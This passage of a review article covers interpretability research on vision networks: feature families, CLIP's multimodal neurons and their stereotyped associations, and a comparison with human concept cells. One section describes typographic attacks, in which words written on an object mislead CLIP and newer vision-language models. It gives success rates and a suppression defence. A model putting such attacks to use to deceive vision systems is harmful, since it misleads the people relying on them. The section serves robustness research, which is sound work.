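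In a follow-up, *Group Crosscoders for Mechanistic Analysis of Symmetry* (2024), Gorton searched for families of features automatically. The method gives the network each image in 32 versions, rotated in 16 steps with and without a mirror flip, and learns features that predict the activations for all of them from the original image alone. It then treats two features as similar if rotating or flipping one makes it match the other. The resulting groups largely correspond to the families that the 2020 team drew up by hand, such as curves and boundaries. The comparison ensures that rotated copies of a curve end up close together, but not that curves and boundaries form separate groups, so their separation is some evidence that the handmade families were real. Gorton adds that researchers no longer favour analysing individual neurons.

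### Do other networks and brains form the same features?

Olah and colleagues described their evidence for universality as anecdotal. They had found curve detectors and high-low frequency detectors in AlexNet, InceptionV1, VGG19 and a version of ResNet, and had seen a couple of simple features form in networks trained on scenes instead of ImageNet. Earlier work had found highly correlated neurons in different networks, but they did not consider the correlations conclusive, because a neuron for fur and a neuron for dogs' bodies could correlate closely while detecting different things. A better test would identify the features that neurons detect in each network and then check whether similar weights produce those features.

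*High-Low Frequency Detectors* reports finding these detectors in four architectures, always between 29% and 33% of the way through the network. In AlexNet and in versions of Inception and ResNet, the detectors also combined a fine-texture component with a smooth one, as they do in InceptionV1. This is good evidence for a shared circuit, but it concerns one simple feature in convolutional networks, nearly all trained on ImageNet. In an AlexNet trained on scenes, the researchers found only candidate detectors, in three orientations. Later work on "Rosetta neurons" searches for matching neurons across models more systematically.

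Olah and colleagues thought that finding a feature in artificial networks first and later in a brain would be extremely strong evidence for universality. Some neuroscientists had suggested to them that high-low frequency detectors might be such a feature. In *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields*, Ding, Tran and colleagues (2026) report cells in mice that are similar to these detectors.

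They recorded cells in the primary visual cortex, the first area of the cortex to process vision, while mice looked at 5,100 photographs. They then trained a convolutional network to predict each cell's responses. They used the network to produce 20 images per cell that differed from each other as much as possible while still giving at least 85% of the predicted response to the cell's best image. When they showed these images to the same mice, the cells responded at about 75% of the level for the best image, reasonably close to the prediction.

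Many cells divided their field of view into two parts. One part responded most to a fixed pattern, while the other responded to a texture even when the texture shifted. In about three-quarters of the cells, the second part responded most to higher frequencies than the first. The researchers also filled bird outlines with one set of stripes and the background with another. According to the model, 99.1% of the cells responded most to an image that contained a boundary. The two sides of that boundary differed only in frequency for 39.2% of the cells, only in orientation for 21.6%, and in both for 38.3%.

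Ding and colleagues say that the division closely parallels high-low frequency detectors. They did not base their images on any assumed feature, which makes the resemblance more convincing than if they had searched for it. But they did not compare the cells with the artificial neurons directly, and the tests with striped birds used the model's predictions, not recordings from mice. The cells also tolerate shifts in texture on only one side, which nobody has reported for the artificial neurons. The result makes it more likely that brains and networks share a way of finding boundaries from texture, but it has little bearing on whether other systems form anything like InceptionV1's dog-head circuit.

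## What do the multimodal neurons of CLIP respond to?

The InceptionV1 neurons that Olah's team studied respond to how things look, such as the shape of a curve or the head of a dog. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021) describes neurons in CLIP that respond to one subject across very different kinds of image. The best-known example responds to photographs of spiders and of Spider-Man in costume, to comic-book drawings, to spider-themed icons, and to images of the word "spider". It also responds to heroes and villains from half a century of Spider-Man comics and films. By contrast, an InceptionV1 neuron that detects people responds to photographs of faces but not significantly to drawings of faces or to text.

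These neurons are in CLIP's image encoder, so "text" here means printed or handwritten words visible in the picture, not input to the text encoder. CLIP's training doesn't directly reward the image encoder for treating a picture of a word like a picture of the thing it names.

Goh and colleagues think such neurons form because captions depend on cultural knowledge. Someone who captions a photograph of a stadium may need to know the sport and even the player. They also looked at an earlier version of the model, trained with a language-modelling objective instead of CLIP's contrastive one, and its features seemed similar. This suggests that learning from captions matters more than how CLIP compares them with images.

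### How the researchers examined the neurons

"Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks" studied the final convolutional layer of four CLIP models, focusing on a mid-sized one, RN50x4, which has about 2,560 neurons in that layer. The paper found multimodal neurons in models of every size, although feature visualization worked poorly on the largest. For each neuron, it examined the dataset images that activated the neuron most, images optimized to activate it, and the English words that activated it most when drawn as images.

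Ordinary feature visualization has trouble with a neuron that responds to a face, a logo and a word. It tends to blend them into one nonsensical picture or to show only one of them. The team therefore developed faceted feature visualization, which steers the picture towards a chosen theme, such as faces. They first train a linear classifier to tell images on that theme from ordinary images, using the activations of an earlier layer. They then look for the image x that maximises

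f(g(x)) + wᵀ(g(x) ⊙ ∇f(g(x))).

Here g(x) is the list of activations in the earlier layer, f computes the neuron's activation from that list, and w holds the classifier's weights. The gradient ∇f measures how much a small increase in each earlier activation would raise the neuron's activation, and ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry. The second term therefore rewards earlier activations that both fit the theme and excite the neuron. An activation that fits the theme but doesn't affect the neuron has a gradient of zero and adds nothing to the term, so the method doesn't simply add a face to every picture. But the researcher chooses the theme, so the pictures can't show how strongly a neuron responds to faces compared with words.

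To estimate how many neurons are interpretable, the team classified a sample of 50 from the layer. They judged 76% interpretable (95% confidence interval 64% to 88%) and 18% polysemantic with interpretable parts, and could not explain the other 6%. The interval accounts for the small sample, but not for the possibility that the researchers saw themes in neurons that had none because they were looking for them.

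Some of the polysemantic neurons, which Goh and colleagues call "conjoined", combine concepts that have a superficial link. One responds to Philadelphia, the Philippines and the name Philip. The concepts overlap in one form, here the spelling of their names, and the neuron also responds to each of them beyond that overlap. The InceptionV1 neuron for cats and cars, by contrast, combines two subjects with no obvious connection. Conjoined neurons might be left over from early in training, when the network couldn't yet tell the words apart, or they might help it store more concepts. The team had not ruled out coincidence, because two concepts with many associations are likely to overlap somewhere.

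### People, emotions and regions

Goh and colleagues sorted the neurons by hand into families, including holidays, brands, art styles and fictional worlds. They examined three families in detail.

Person neurons respond to a public figure and to things associated with that person. One for Jesus responds to crosses, crowns of thorns, paintings of him and his written name. One for Hitler responds to his face, Nazi symbols and German food, a looser association. Different models have neurons for different people, and Donald Trump was the only person for whom the researchers found one in every model. The training data dates from 2019, and they suspect that data from 2016 would also have produced a neuron for Hillary Clinton.

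CLIP has dozens of emotion neurons. A happiness neuron responds to smiles and to words like "joy", while a surprise neuron responds to "OMG!" and to shocked faces, even when most of the face is hidden. These neurons respond to outward signs of an emotion, which may not match what the person in the picture feels. Some neurons that mainly respond to other things also help represent emotions, such as a prison neuron that contributes to "persecuted".

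Region neurons respond to the place names, buildings, clothing, wildlife and well-known people of an area, and to the faces of its most common ethnic group. Many also respond to their region on an unlabeled world map. For 64 neurons (2.5%) in RN50x4, the five most activating words were all explicitly geographic. That count misses neurons such as a Canada neuron that responds to "hockey", so the team estimated that about 4% of neurons are region neurons, or up to 8% on a looser definition.

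A neuron's strongest responses can be misleading. The label "East Africa" fits the strongest responses of one region neuron but poorly describes what it responds to most of the time. A team member labelled more than 400 images without seeing how much each had activated the neuron. The strongest activations came from flags, country names and other national symbols. At middling levels, which are much more common, the neuron seemed to respond mostly to people's ethnicity.

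Other neurons link groups of people to harmful stereotypes. OpenAI's announcement of the research lists a "Middle East" neuron associated with terrorism, an "immigration" neuron that responds to Latin America, and one that fires for both dark-skinned people and gorillas. The first association also appears across the whole layer. Goh and colleagues took the layer's activations for pictures of the word "terrorist" and of other words, subtracted from each the average for pictures of 10,000 English words, and compared the results. "Muslims" had a cosine similarity of 0.52 to "terrorist", the highest of any word that did not contain "terror".

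### How selective is the Trump neuron?

The researchers studied the Trump neuron most closely. They divided its range of activation into equal steps, took a fixed number of images from each step and sorted about 650 by hand. When the activation was more than 30 standard deviations above zero, over 90% of the images were related to Trump. The category was broad because the neuron responds to photographs, caricatures and effigies of him, and to slogans such as "Make America Great Again".

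This is strong evidence of precision at high activations, but it provides little evidence about recall. Most images barely activate the neuron, so a picture of Trump that failed to excite it would be hard to find among the huge number of unrelated pictures with activations near zero. Taking the same number of images from each step also doesn't show how rare strong activations are.

A second test started from the people instead. The team searched the web for pictures of public figures giving a speech at a microphone, kept those that showed the face clearly, and recorded the neuron's response. Photographs of Trump activated it most, followed by those of his close associates Mike Pence and Steve Bannon. This partly answers the objection about recall, but only for clear photographs of people speaking at a microphone.

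The neuron's input was strongly negative for some subjects, including rainbow flags and Martin Luther King Jr. Only four images in the original sample were about black or gay rights, so the team collected 20 more, and the input was negative for these too. ReLU sets negative values to zero, so later layers can't distinguish these images from ones that merely fail to excite the neuron.

The Trump neuron also responds to Trump's associates, but more weakly, so Goh and colleagues compared it to a landscape in which Trump is the tallest peak. They were wary of the term "concept neuron" because they thought it might encourage people to read too much into these units. They preferred to think of the neurons as visual versions of the topics in a language model, active for anything likely to come up in the same discussion. That seems a better description of the Trump neuron than "Trump detector". A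 moderate activation may come from a picture of Pence, so anyone interpreting the neuron also has to consider how strongly it is active.

### How neurons combine

CLIP can recognise many more things than it has neurons for. To see how it does so, the team trained a linear classifier to sort ImageNet photographs using the final layer's neurons. The classifier scores each category by adding up weighted activations, and the team forced most of the weights to zero, leaving an average of three neurons per category. The correct category was among the classifier's five highest-scoring for 56.4% of images. This is poor by modern standards, but five random guesses among the 1,000 categories would include the correct one only 0.5% of the time.

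Many of the neurons the classifier used stand for broader groups than ImageNet's categories. A bird neuron counts in favour of bald eagles, magpies and albatrosses, and another neuron counts in favour of violins, banjos and guitars. In this classifier, "bird" nearly has a local code, while "magpie" depends on a combination of neurons. The groups roughly resemble the hierarchy behind ImageNet's categories, although CLIP's training did not include that hierarchy.

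The researchers also examined how neurons contribute to CLIP's own match between an image and a caption. If x is the list of neuron activations and t is the caption's vector, the score is approximately

xᵀWt / (‖x‖ ‖t‖),

where W is a fixed table of weights. For a given caption, Wt is a list with one weight per neuron, which measures how much that neuron's activity raises the score. The approximation ignores where in the image each neuron is active.

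With captions such as "I feel jealous", this method gives simple sums of neurons. Jealous is success plus grumpy, bored is relaxed plus grumpy, and surprised is celebration plus shock. Some combinations depend on stereotypes. For example, a neuron for Asian culture contributes to "pressured". The sums are simpler than the network itself because the team used a method that favours small sets of neurons and then removed some text-related neurons by hand. The team also artificially raised the activation of the most important neuron in each sum on a blank image, and the score for the corresponding emotion rose. This is direct evidence that the neuron can affect the output, but it doesn't show that the short sum accounts for most of the score.

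Combinations of neurons also help to explain how CLIP represents concepts without a neuron of their own, including most of the people it recognises. The Trump neuron, for instance, contributes to representing Pence. San Francisco is harder to explain. CLIP could often recognise that the researchers' own photographs came from the city, and sometimes from a particular neighbourhood. Yet they found no San Francisco neuron, and the concept did not break down neatly into neurons for ideas such as "California" and "city". OpenAI suggests that the information lies along a direction or in some more complicated structure.

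### Splitting a neuron's contribution by attention head

The caption scores above treat each neuron as having one effect on the output. Bu and Gandelsman (2025), in *Interpreting ResNet-based CLIP via Neuron-Attention Decomposition*, examined that step more closely. In the convolutional versions of CLIP, several attention heads turn the last layer's grids of activations into the final image vector. Each head gives different weights to different parts of the picture, and the model adds up their results. Apart from constant terms, the image vector is

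Σₙ Σₕ sₙₕ vₙₕ,

where sₙₕ is the average activation of neuron n over the picture, using the weights of head h, and vₙₕ is a fixed vector for that neuron and head. Researchers can compare these vectors directly with CLIP's vectors for words.

A neuron's effect can therefore depend on which heads attend to the area where it is active. Suppose a neuron has the vector (1, 0) through one head and (0, 1) through another. The neuron moves the image vector sideways if only the first head attends to the active area, and upwards if only the second does.

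Bu and Gandelsman measured how much this matters in a larger model, RN50x16, which classified 70.7% of ImageNet images correctly. Replacing each neuron-head pair's contribution with a single direction left accuracy unchanged, as the formula implies, because each pair contributes a number multiplied by a fixed vector. Allowing each neuron only one direction across all heads reduced accuracy to 66.9%, so one direction captures most, but not all, of what a neuron contributes to classification. With four directions per neuron, accuracy was 70.0%.

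When the researchers kept the most important 20% of the pairs and replaced the rest with their average contributions, accuracy fell by only about 5%. Some pairs seem to represent a narrower concept than the neuron does. Neuron 624 responds to butterflies in general, but its contribution through head 21 is largest for images of butterflies on clothing.

The researchers found several such sub-concepts in each of the six neurons they inspected. The six neurons came from 30 chosen because each closely matched an English word, so they may be unusually clear. ChatGPT helped compare the images and suggest the sub-concepts. Comparison with text did not reveal them, since the vector for neuron 624 and head 21 was much closer to "butterfly" than to "butterfly clothing". Many neuron-head pairs still respond to unrelated things, so splitting neurons this way reduces the mixing of meanings but does not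 remove it.

### Writing on an object can change what CLIP recognises

If a neuron responds to both a thing and its name, writing the name on a different object might make CLIP misclassify that object. Goh and colleagues call this a typographic attack. In one example, they pasted the word "pizza" eight times on a photograph of a chihuahua, and a classifier's top prediction changed to "pizza". Handwritten labels on everyday objects often caused misclassifications too.

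The team tested the attacks on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, using a classifier trained on CLIP's features. They counted an attack as successful if it changed the classifier's top prediction to the intended category. The word "trash" changed the prediction to "waste container" 95.4% of the time, while dollar signs changed it to "piggy bank" 36.4% of the time. Each attack changed only 7 to 8% of the pixels. Without added text, the classifier was correct on 74.2% of the images.

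The researchers used what they knew about individual neurons to predict which text would work, choosing "trash" and the dollar signs after finding neurons that responded to them. The finance neuron, for instance, responds to both piggy banks and "$$$". The attacks show that activity caused by text changes the network's answer, but they don't show that one neuron is responsible, because the added text affects many neurons at once. Ablating the finance neuron and repeating the attack would test its role more directly.

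Goh and colleagues compared these errors to the Stroop effect, in which people are slower and less accurate at naming the ink colour of a word that spells a different colour. *Feature Competition and Its Representational Origins in Vision–Language Models* (Teker, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) tested CLIP on 90 images of such words. With ten captions that each named a different word, CLIP chose the correct one 97.8% of the time. With ten captions that each named a different ink colour, it chose correctly only about 20% of the time. CLIP computes the same image vector whichever captions are used, so it can't ignore the word when the captions name ink colours.

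When Teker and colleagues scrambled the letters into nonsense words, about 78% of CLIP's answers matched the ink colour. The interference therefore comes largely from recognising the word rather than from the presence of letters. They also found that adding words to coloured images separated their vectors more than adding colours to images of words did.

### Do newer models make the same mistake?

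Newer models are often more robust, but many still make this mistake. For *SCAM*, Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues (2025) photographed objects, each beside a sticky note with an unrelated word written on it. Each model had to choose between the object's name and the written word, once with the writing visible and once with it covered. Across 99 CLIP-like models, the writing lowered accuracy by 26 percentage points on average. The table compares one of OpenAI's original CLIP models with several models that generate text.

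| Model | Accuracy with the word covered | Accuracy with the word visible |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP RN50 | 97.8% | 36.6% |
| LLaVA 1.6, 7B | 97.5% | 58.4% |
| LLaVA 1.6, 34B | 99.0% | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 99.3% | 91.1% |
| GPT-4o | 99.5% | 96.8% |

Random guessing would score 50%, so the CLIP model, at 36.6%, usually chose the written word. Larger CLIP-type models were no more robust than smaller ones, but training data had a large effect. With the word visible, one architecture scored from 68% to 92%, depending on the dataset it was trained on.

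Among models that generate text, those with larger language models tended to do better. Both LLaVA models in the table use an image encoder from OpenAI that scored only 33.9% when tested alone. The larger LLaVA scored 84.9%, which suggests that the encoder still carries information about the object and that a good language model can use it. Westerhoff and colleagues caution that size isn't the only factor, since a 90-billion-parameter Llama model did worse than the larger LLaVA.

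GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 date from 2024 and 2025, so their scores are a poor guide to the best models of late 2026. *A Systematic Study of Cross-Modal Typographic Attacks on Audio-Visual Reasoning* (2026) tested newer models, but with misleading speech instead of writing. On one benchmark, the speech redirected Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview's answers to only 0.15% of visual questions. The models went wrong far more often on another benchmark, where the speech stated one of the possible answers.

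Smaller open models remain easy to mislead with writing. *QuISE* (Lu, Yin and Huang, 2026) tested Qwen2.5-VL and LLaVA-OneVision on 600 images with misleading text. The models averaged 57.1% accuracy, compared with 88.9% on the original images. Changes to the look of the text, such as blurring or rotating it, raised accuracy to 64.6%, while changing or removing its meaning raised it to 86.6%. This suggests that the models were responding to what the words meant, although the comparison doesn't isolate meaning perfectly because the second group of changes included deleting the text.

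### Separating reading from recognising objects

In transformer versions of CLIP, researchers have traced the effect of written words to particular attention heads. *Dyslexify* (2025) used simple classifiers to test what information each layer contained. Information about objects built up gradually, while information about written words appeared abruptly in the second half of the network. Attention layers seemed to add information that the classifiers could detect, and the feed-forward layers between them seemed to remove or obscure it.

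In *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*, Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026) looked for the attention heads that carry information about text in images. They trained a sparse autoencoder variant that kept each head's features separate. In some heads, most features responded to images that had little in common except written text. They then stopped these heads from passing information from the image patches to the summary that CLIP uses for classification.

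This reduced the attacks' effect and did little harm to ordinary recognition. Averaged over five CLIP models, accuracy rose from 45.6% to 82.4% on one set of only 180 attacked photographs and fell from 81.5% to 80.5% on ordinary images. Accuracy on three other attacked sets rose less, by about 15 to 18 points. Liu and colleagues also tried suppressing a head only when its output was unusually strong, which reduced the loss on ordinary images to 0.2 points but protected less against the attacks.

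In these models, reading and recognising objects depend on partly separate components, even though both affect the same final vector. The neurons that Goh and colleagues described come from the convolutional versions of CLIP, in which nobody has yet shown the same separation. If it exists there too, it should be possible to remove the Spider-Man neuron's response to the word "spider" while leaving its response to the costume intact.

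## Do these neurons resemble the concept cells of the human brain?

CLIP's Spider-Man neuron, reported in 2021, resembles cells that neuroscientists described in the human brain in 2005. Those cells responded to many different pictures of one person and sometimes to the person's written name. The discovery revived an old argument about whether a brain cell can represent one person or thing and nothing else.

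### The grandmother cell

In 1967 the Polish neurophysiologist Jerzy Konorski predicted that such cells exist and called them gnostic units, from the Greek word for knowledge. He was extending the work of David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel, who had found that cells early in the visual system respond to lines at particular angles and pass signals to cells that respond to more complex shapes. Konorski reasoned that if this continued through enough stages, the last cells would respond to whole faces and objects.

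The better-known name, "grandmother cell", comes from a fictional story Jerry Lettvin told students at MIT in 1969. In the story, a Russian neurosurgeon erased a patient's concept of "mother" by destroying the several thousand cells that represented it, and then moved on to grandmother cells.

As the story implies, Lettvin didn't think that each concept depends on a single cell, and neither did Konorski. Many cells might represent your grandmother, so losing one would do no harm. The controversial claim is that none of those cells represents anyone or anything else.

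### Recording from people with epilepsy

Researchers can rarely record single cells in a living human brain. The main opportunity comes from people with epilepsy whose seizures don't respond to drugs. Before operating, surgeons may implant electrodes for a week or more to find where the seizures begin. Fine wires at the electrode tips can pick up the electrical pulses, or spikes, of nearby cells. Many of the electrodes go into the medial temporal lobe, which includes the hippocampus and is essential for forming new memories.

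Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues (2005), in *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain*, tested eight of these patients. In a screening session, they showed about 94 pictures of famous people, landmarks, animals and objects, each six times for one second. In later sessions they showed three to eight different pictures of whatever had produced a response. A response counted only if it exceeded the cell's usual activity by five standard deviations and included at least two spikes.

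The researchers analysed 993 signals. Of these, 343 each came from a single cell, and 650 each came from a few neighbouring cells that they could not tell apart. Counts of "cells" in this field usually include both. Only 132 signals responded to at least one picture, and these responded on average to 2.8% of the pictures.

The most famous of these cells was in one patient's left hippocampus. It responded to all seven pictures of the actress Jennifer Aniston alone, and weakly or not at all to the other 80 pictures, including those of Aniston with the actor Brad Pitt. The cell was nearly silent most of the time, but it fired about five spikes between 300 and 600 milliseconds after each of the seven pictures appeared.

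The researchers measured invariance as the area under a curve that plots hits against false alarms. This area equals the chance that a random picture of the cell's preferred person produces a stronger response than a random picture of something else. A cell that doesn't distinguish the person from other things scores about 0.5, and the Aniston cell scored 1.00. In 51 of the 132 responsive recordings, the score for one person or thing was higher than the score for any of 99 randomly chosen sets of pictures.

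A cell in another patient responded to photographs and a drawing of the actress Halle Berry, pictures of her dressed as Catwoman and the written words "Halle Berry", but not to pictures of someone else as Catwoman. A written name looks nothing like a face, so visual resemblance can't explain these responses. A third example suggests that responses can follow what the patient believes. One recording showed responses to both the Sydney Opera House and the Baha'i Temple in India, which the patient mistook for the Opera House. The buildings have similar shapes, so responses to the pictures alone would not be convincing evidence of this, but the words "Sydney Opera" also produced a response.

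Only eight of the 132 responsive recordings showed a selective response to both a person or thing and its written name, although the researchers did not test names in three of their 21 sessions. A 2009 follow-up by members of the same group added spoken names. Roy (2013), in *An extension of the localist representation theory*, quotes its descriptions of a cell that responded to pictures of Oprah Winfrey and to her written and spoken name, and of another that responded likewise to Saddam Hussein.

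### Why the discoverers did not call them grandmother cells

Quian Quiroga and colleagues gave three reasons for thinking that their cells responded to more than one thing. Some had responded to more than one person or object. The sessions were too short to test more than a tiny part of what a patient knows. And if each cell responded to only one person or object, the researchers would have been very unlikely to find it so quickly.

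The 2005 figures give only modest support to the first reason. Eight of the 51 invariant recordings showed responses to two things, but six of those eight came from several cells at once, so each cell may have responded to only one thing. Later examples are more persuasive. *How Human Single-Neuron Recordings Can Help Us Understand Cognition* (Kubska and Kamiński, 2021) recounts that the Aniston cell also responded to Lisa Kudrow, Aniston's co-star in *Friends*, and that a cell that responded to Luke Skywalker also responded to Yoda.

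The third reason is a statistical argument about sampling. Suppose a patient knows 10,000 people, places and things, and each cell responds to exactly one of them. A set of 100 pictures covers 1% of what the patient knows, so researchers who record 100 cells should expect one to respond. In practice, about 15 do. If all cells are equally selective, the chance p that a cell responds to a given picture must satisfy

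1 − (1 − p)¹⁰⁰ = 0.15,

so p is about 0.0016. A cell with this response rate would respond to about 16 of the 10,000 things, or about 49 if the patient knew 30,000. Published estimates run higher, from about 50 to 150 things per cell. A response rate of 0.5% would give that range for someone who knows 10,000 to 30,000 things.

The same calculation explains why so many cells seem to respond to only one thing. If a cell responds to 16 out of 10,000 things, a set of 100 pictures will usually include none of them, and will very rarely include more than one. More than nine in ten of the cells that respond at all would therefore respond to only one picture. Waydo, Kraskov and colleagues used a similar probabilistic analysis in *Sparse Representation in the Human Medial Temporal Lobe* and concluded that the recordings fit a sparse code, in which each cell responds to a small fraction of things.

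Two features of the experiments bias the estimate in opposite directions. Rey, Ison and colleagues (2014), in *Single-cell recordings in the human medial temporal lobe*, explain that researchers choose pictures to suit each patient, often including relatives and friends. Cells in this region respond more readily to things that matter to the patient, so these pictures produce more responses than a random sample of things the patient knows would. But researchers easily miss cells that rarely fire. One wire picked up 17,439 spikes in 16 minutes, and only about 1% of them came from a cell that responded to the Taj Mahal. That cell's response became visible only after software sorted the spikes by shape.

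Collins and Jin argue in *Grandmother cells and the storage capacity of the human brain* that counting the silent cells could reverse the conclusion. Silent cells may outnumber the reported ones by 30 to 1, which would raise the 100 cells in the example to 3,100. If each responded to one thing in 10,000, about 31 would respond to at least one of 100 pictures, more than the 15 that researchers find. Collins and Jin also reject the assumption that all cells are equally selective. Their analysis of the 2005 data suggests that fewer than 5% of the detected cells respond to many things, while the rest respond so rarely that they could be grandmother cells.

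This is a serious objection to the arithmetic, because nobody knows how many silent cells the wires miss or why those cells are silent. But it only shows that the data are compatible with grandmother cells, and it doesn't explain why a cell for Luke Skywalker would also respond to Yoda.

### Bowers's defence of local codes

The psychologist Jeffrey Bowers offered one possible explanation when he defended grandmother cells in 2009. As Roy quotes him, the central claim of a local code is that a cell "codes for one familiar thing" and doesn't directly help represent anything else. On this definition, a cell may respond to things it doesn't represent. The Oprah Winfrey cell, for example, also responded to the actress Whoopi Goldberg, but less strongly. That response could be a by-product of her similarity to Winfrey, much as steam can set off a smoke alarm.

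Bowers's distinction is reasonable in principle, but it makes the theory very hard to test. If weak responses don't count, only a cell that responds strongly to two things could be evidence against it. Even then, a defender can say the cell represents something broader, so that the Aniston cell represents *Friends* or the Skywalker cell represents the Jedi. Whether these are grandmother cells then depends largely on the definition. Roy's definition is even broader and includes cells that respond to whole categories, such as animals or houses.

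In *The Value of Failure in Science*, a history of the grandmother cell idea, Barwich makes the related criticism that showing such cells are possible is too weak a reason to accept them. In a commentary on that article, Roy (2020) disputes her view that the idea has failed.

Recordings alone can't settle the disagreement, because Bowers's definition concerns what a cell contributes as well as when it fires. A direct test would be to change the activity of the Winfrey cell and check whether the patient became worse at recognising Winfrey but not Goldberg. The test would probably show no effect, because the Winfrey cell is likely to be one of many that respond to her. A statistical estimate suggests that up to about a million of the roughly one billion cells in the medial temporal lobe respond to a given concept.

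### Does the story around a person matter?

In rats and monkeys, many hippocampal cells respond differently when the surroundings or the task change. Rey, Panagiotaropoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Lack of context modulation in human single neuron responses*, tested whether human cells do the same. In each session, they chose two people or places that cells had responded to and put each into two short stories. In one story, the narrator meets the actor Jackie Chan at the Iguazu waterfalls at Christmas. Nine patients learned the stories and then told them from memory, repeating the cycle 10 to 15 times.

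While patients were learning the stories, 33 of the 737 cells responded more to one person or place than to the other. Which story the person or place appeared in made no significant difference to 32 of these 33 cells, or to any of the 22 that the researchers could follow during recall. Zero out of 22 is still compatible with the story affecting up to about 13% of such cells, but in further tests most responses to the two stories were statistically equivalent. A decoder using all the cells together identified the person or place 84% of the time and the story 46% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

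The cells therefore seem to represent who is in a story and not what happens in it. The brain must store the difference between the two stories somewhere else, perhaps in other cells or in the connections between them.

*Episodic memory consolidation by reactivation of human concept neurons during sleep* (Niediek, Reber and colleagues, 2026) gives a better idea of how common responses to names are. The researchers followed 1,415 cells in 17 patients overnight, and 339 responded to at least one picture in a story the patients learned. They excluded 25 cells that responded to more than one picture. Of the 314 selective cells left, 86 (27%) also responded to the written name. The share was 43% in the amygdala, 32% in the hippocampus and only 12% in the neighbouring parahippocampal cortex.

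Niediek and colleagues use the term "concept cell" only for those 86. The other 228 may respond to the concept too weakly for a written name to excite them, or they may respond to something about the picture rather than the concept. Each story had at most 12 pictures, so a response to only one of them is weaker evidence of selectivity than a response to only one of 100 would be.

### Do the cells follow meaning or appearance?

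On a rival account, many of these cells respond to things that look alike. *A neuronal code for object representation and memory* (Cao, Brunner and colleagues, 2025) bases this account on recordings of 3,173 cells in the amygdala and hippocampus from four experiments. In the first, 15 patients looked at 500 photographs, ten from each of 50 categories. The researchers ran the same photographs through ResNet and used the activations of its last convolutional layer to place them on a two-dimensional map, with photographs that produced similar activations close together.

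For each cell, they then looked for a patch of the map where the pictures produced more activity than in 1,000 random reshufflings. They found one for 89 of the 874 cells they analysed, or about 10%. On average, a patch contained about 22 pictures from five or six categories.

The map also helped to explain responses to categories. Of the 121 cells that responded selectively to at least one category, 82 responded to several, and for 45 of those the categories were neighbours on the map. One photograph of apples in a room was beside the chairs on the map instead of the other apples, and a cell that responded to chairs also responded to this photograph. Cao and colleagues conclude that cells have receptive fields in a space of visual features, just as cells in the eye have receptive fields in a region of the visual field.

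Arruda and Quian Quiroga (2026), in *Concept Cells and the Neural Bases of Human Memory*, reject this kind of account. They object that:

- the study they criticise showed each picture only once and counted any response two standard deviations above baseline, so many responses could be false positives;
- the patches had odd shapes, with weak responses inside them and strong ones outside;
- cells that responded to one identity took 438 milliseconds to do so, which is late for visual perception and leaves time for memory to contribute;
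- people whose faces are close together on the map may also be related in meaning.

These objections mention faces and identities, so they seem to be aimed at an earlier study of faces by Cao's group, and not all of them apply equally to the work on objects. The complaint about false positives is weaker for objects, because the same pattern appeared in all four experiments and held for new pictures. But the criterion for responding to a category was even looser, at 1.5 standard deviations above baseline, combined with a test for differences between categories. The argument from timing isn't decisive in either case, because a late response could reflect memory or slow processing of what the picture looks like.

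The last objection is the strongest, and the way Cao and colleagues made their map adds to it. ResNet learned from category labels, which pushed pictures of the same category together, so a patch of the map can stand for a shared appearance, a shared category or both. Even the apples are ambiguous, because a photograph of a room resembles a chair in meaning as well as in looks.

Other evidence suggests that at least some cells respond to meaning. Arruda and Quian Quiroga describe one that responded to Mr. T, to his written name and to Dolph Lundgren, but not to Sylvester Stallone. All three acted in the *Rocky* films, but Mr. T and Lundgren don't look alike. A patch in a space of visual features also can't explain why 86 of Niediek's cells responded to a name. In *Single Neuron Coding of Identity*, Rey, Gori and colleagues likewise argue that cells in this region tend not to represent sensory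 details, and that the outer cortex does.

The two sides are now closer than the dispute suggests. In *Computational single-neuron mechanisms of visual object coding in the human temporal lobe*, Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used activity in the patients' own visual cortex to build a new map. At many sites there, activity rose steadily along a direction in feature space, for example from natural to artificial objects. Cells in the medial temporal lobe instead responded to objects within patches of the new map. The researchers say the objects in a patch were similar in both appearance and meaning.

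Both accounts could be right about different cells. A good test would measure each cell's response to strangers who resemble the preferred person, associates who don't, and written names. Cells tuned to appearance should respond to the strangers, and cells tuned to meaning should respond to the names and perhaps to the associates.

### How CLIP's neurons compare

CLIP's multimodal neurons resemble concept cells fairly closely in what makes them respond, but differ much more in how they learn and what they can be used for.

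CLIP's neurons and the brain's concept cells show similar invariance when the input is visual. The Halle Berry cell and the Spider-Man neuron both respond to photographs, drawings, costumes and written words. But CLIP's image encoder receives only images, while concept cells can also respond to a spoken name. *Single-neuron representations of odours in the human brain* describes a cell in the amygdala that responded to a picture of a banana, the written word and the smell.

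Both also respond to things associated with their main concept. CLIP's Trump neuron responds to Mike Pence, and the Aniston cell responded to Lisa Kudrow. But CLIP learned its associations from captions that many people wrote, while a concept cell's associations reflect one person's life. One patient had a cell that responded to four of the researchers running the patient's experiments, a combination that CLIP would be unlikely to learn from internet captions. Some of CLIP's conjoined neurons also link things whose names merely look alike. The multiple preferences researchers have described in concept cells are usually related in meaning, though related pairs are easier to notice.

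It is harder to compare how sparse the two codes are. The Aniston cell fired an average of 0.02 times in the 700 milliseconds before a picture, and most images likewise barely activate the Trump neuron. But a million cells out of a billion is 0.1%, and 0.1% of the roughly 2,560 neurons in the CLIP layer that Goh and colleagues studied is two or three. CLIP has too few neurons to give each thing it recognises its own neuron. The brain has more neurons but must limit its energy use, which favours codes in which few cells are active. CLIP's training did not penalise activity in this way.

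The resemblance does not extend to memory. In the study by Niediek and colleagues, concept cells in the hippocampus and amygdala became more active in the five seconds before a picture appeared, while patients were trying to recall what came next in a story. During deep sleep, cells for different parts of the story became active together again, but not in the order of the story.

Patients can activate these cells deliberately. In an experiment that Roy describes, patients saw two superimposed pictures and tried to make one of them more visible by thinking about it. The activity of four of their cells controlled how visible each picture was. The patients succeeded in 596 of 864 trials, or 69%. CLIP's image encoder has no equivalent, because its activations depend only on the current picture.

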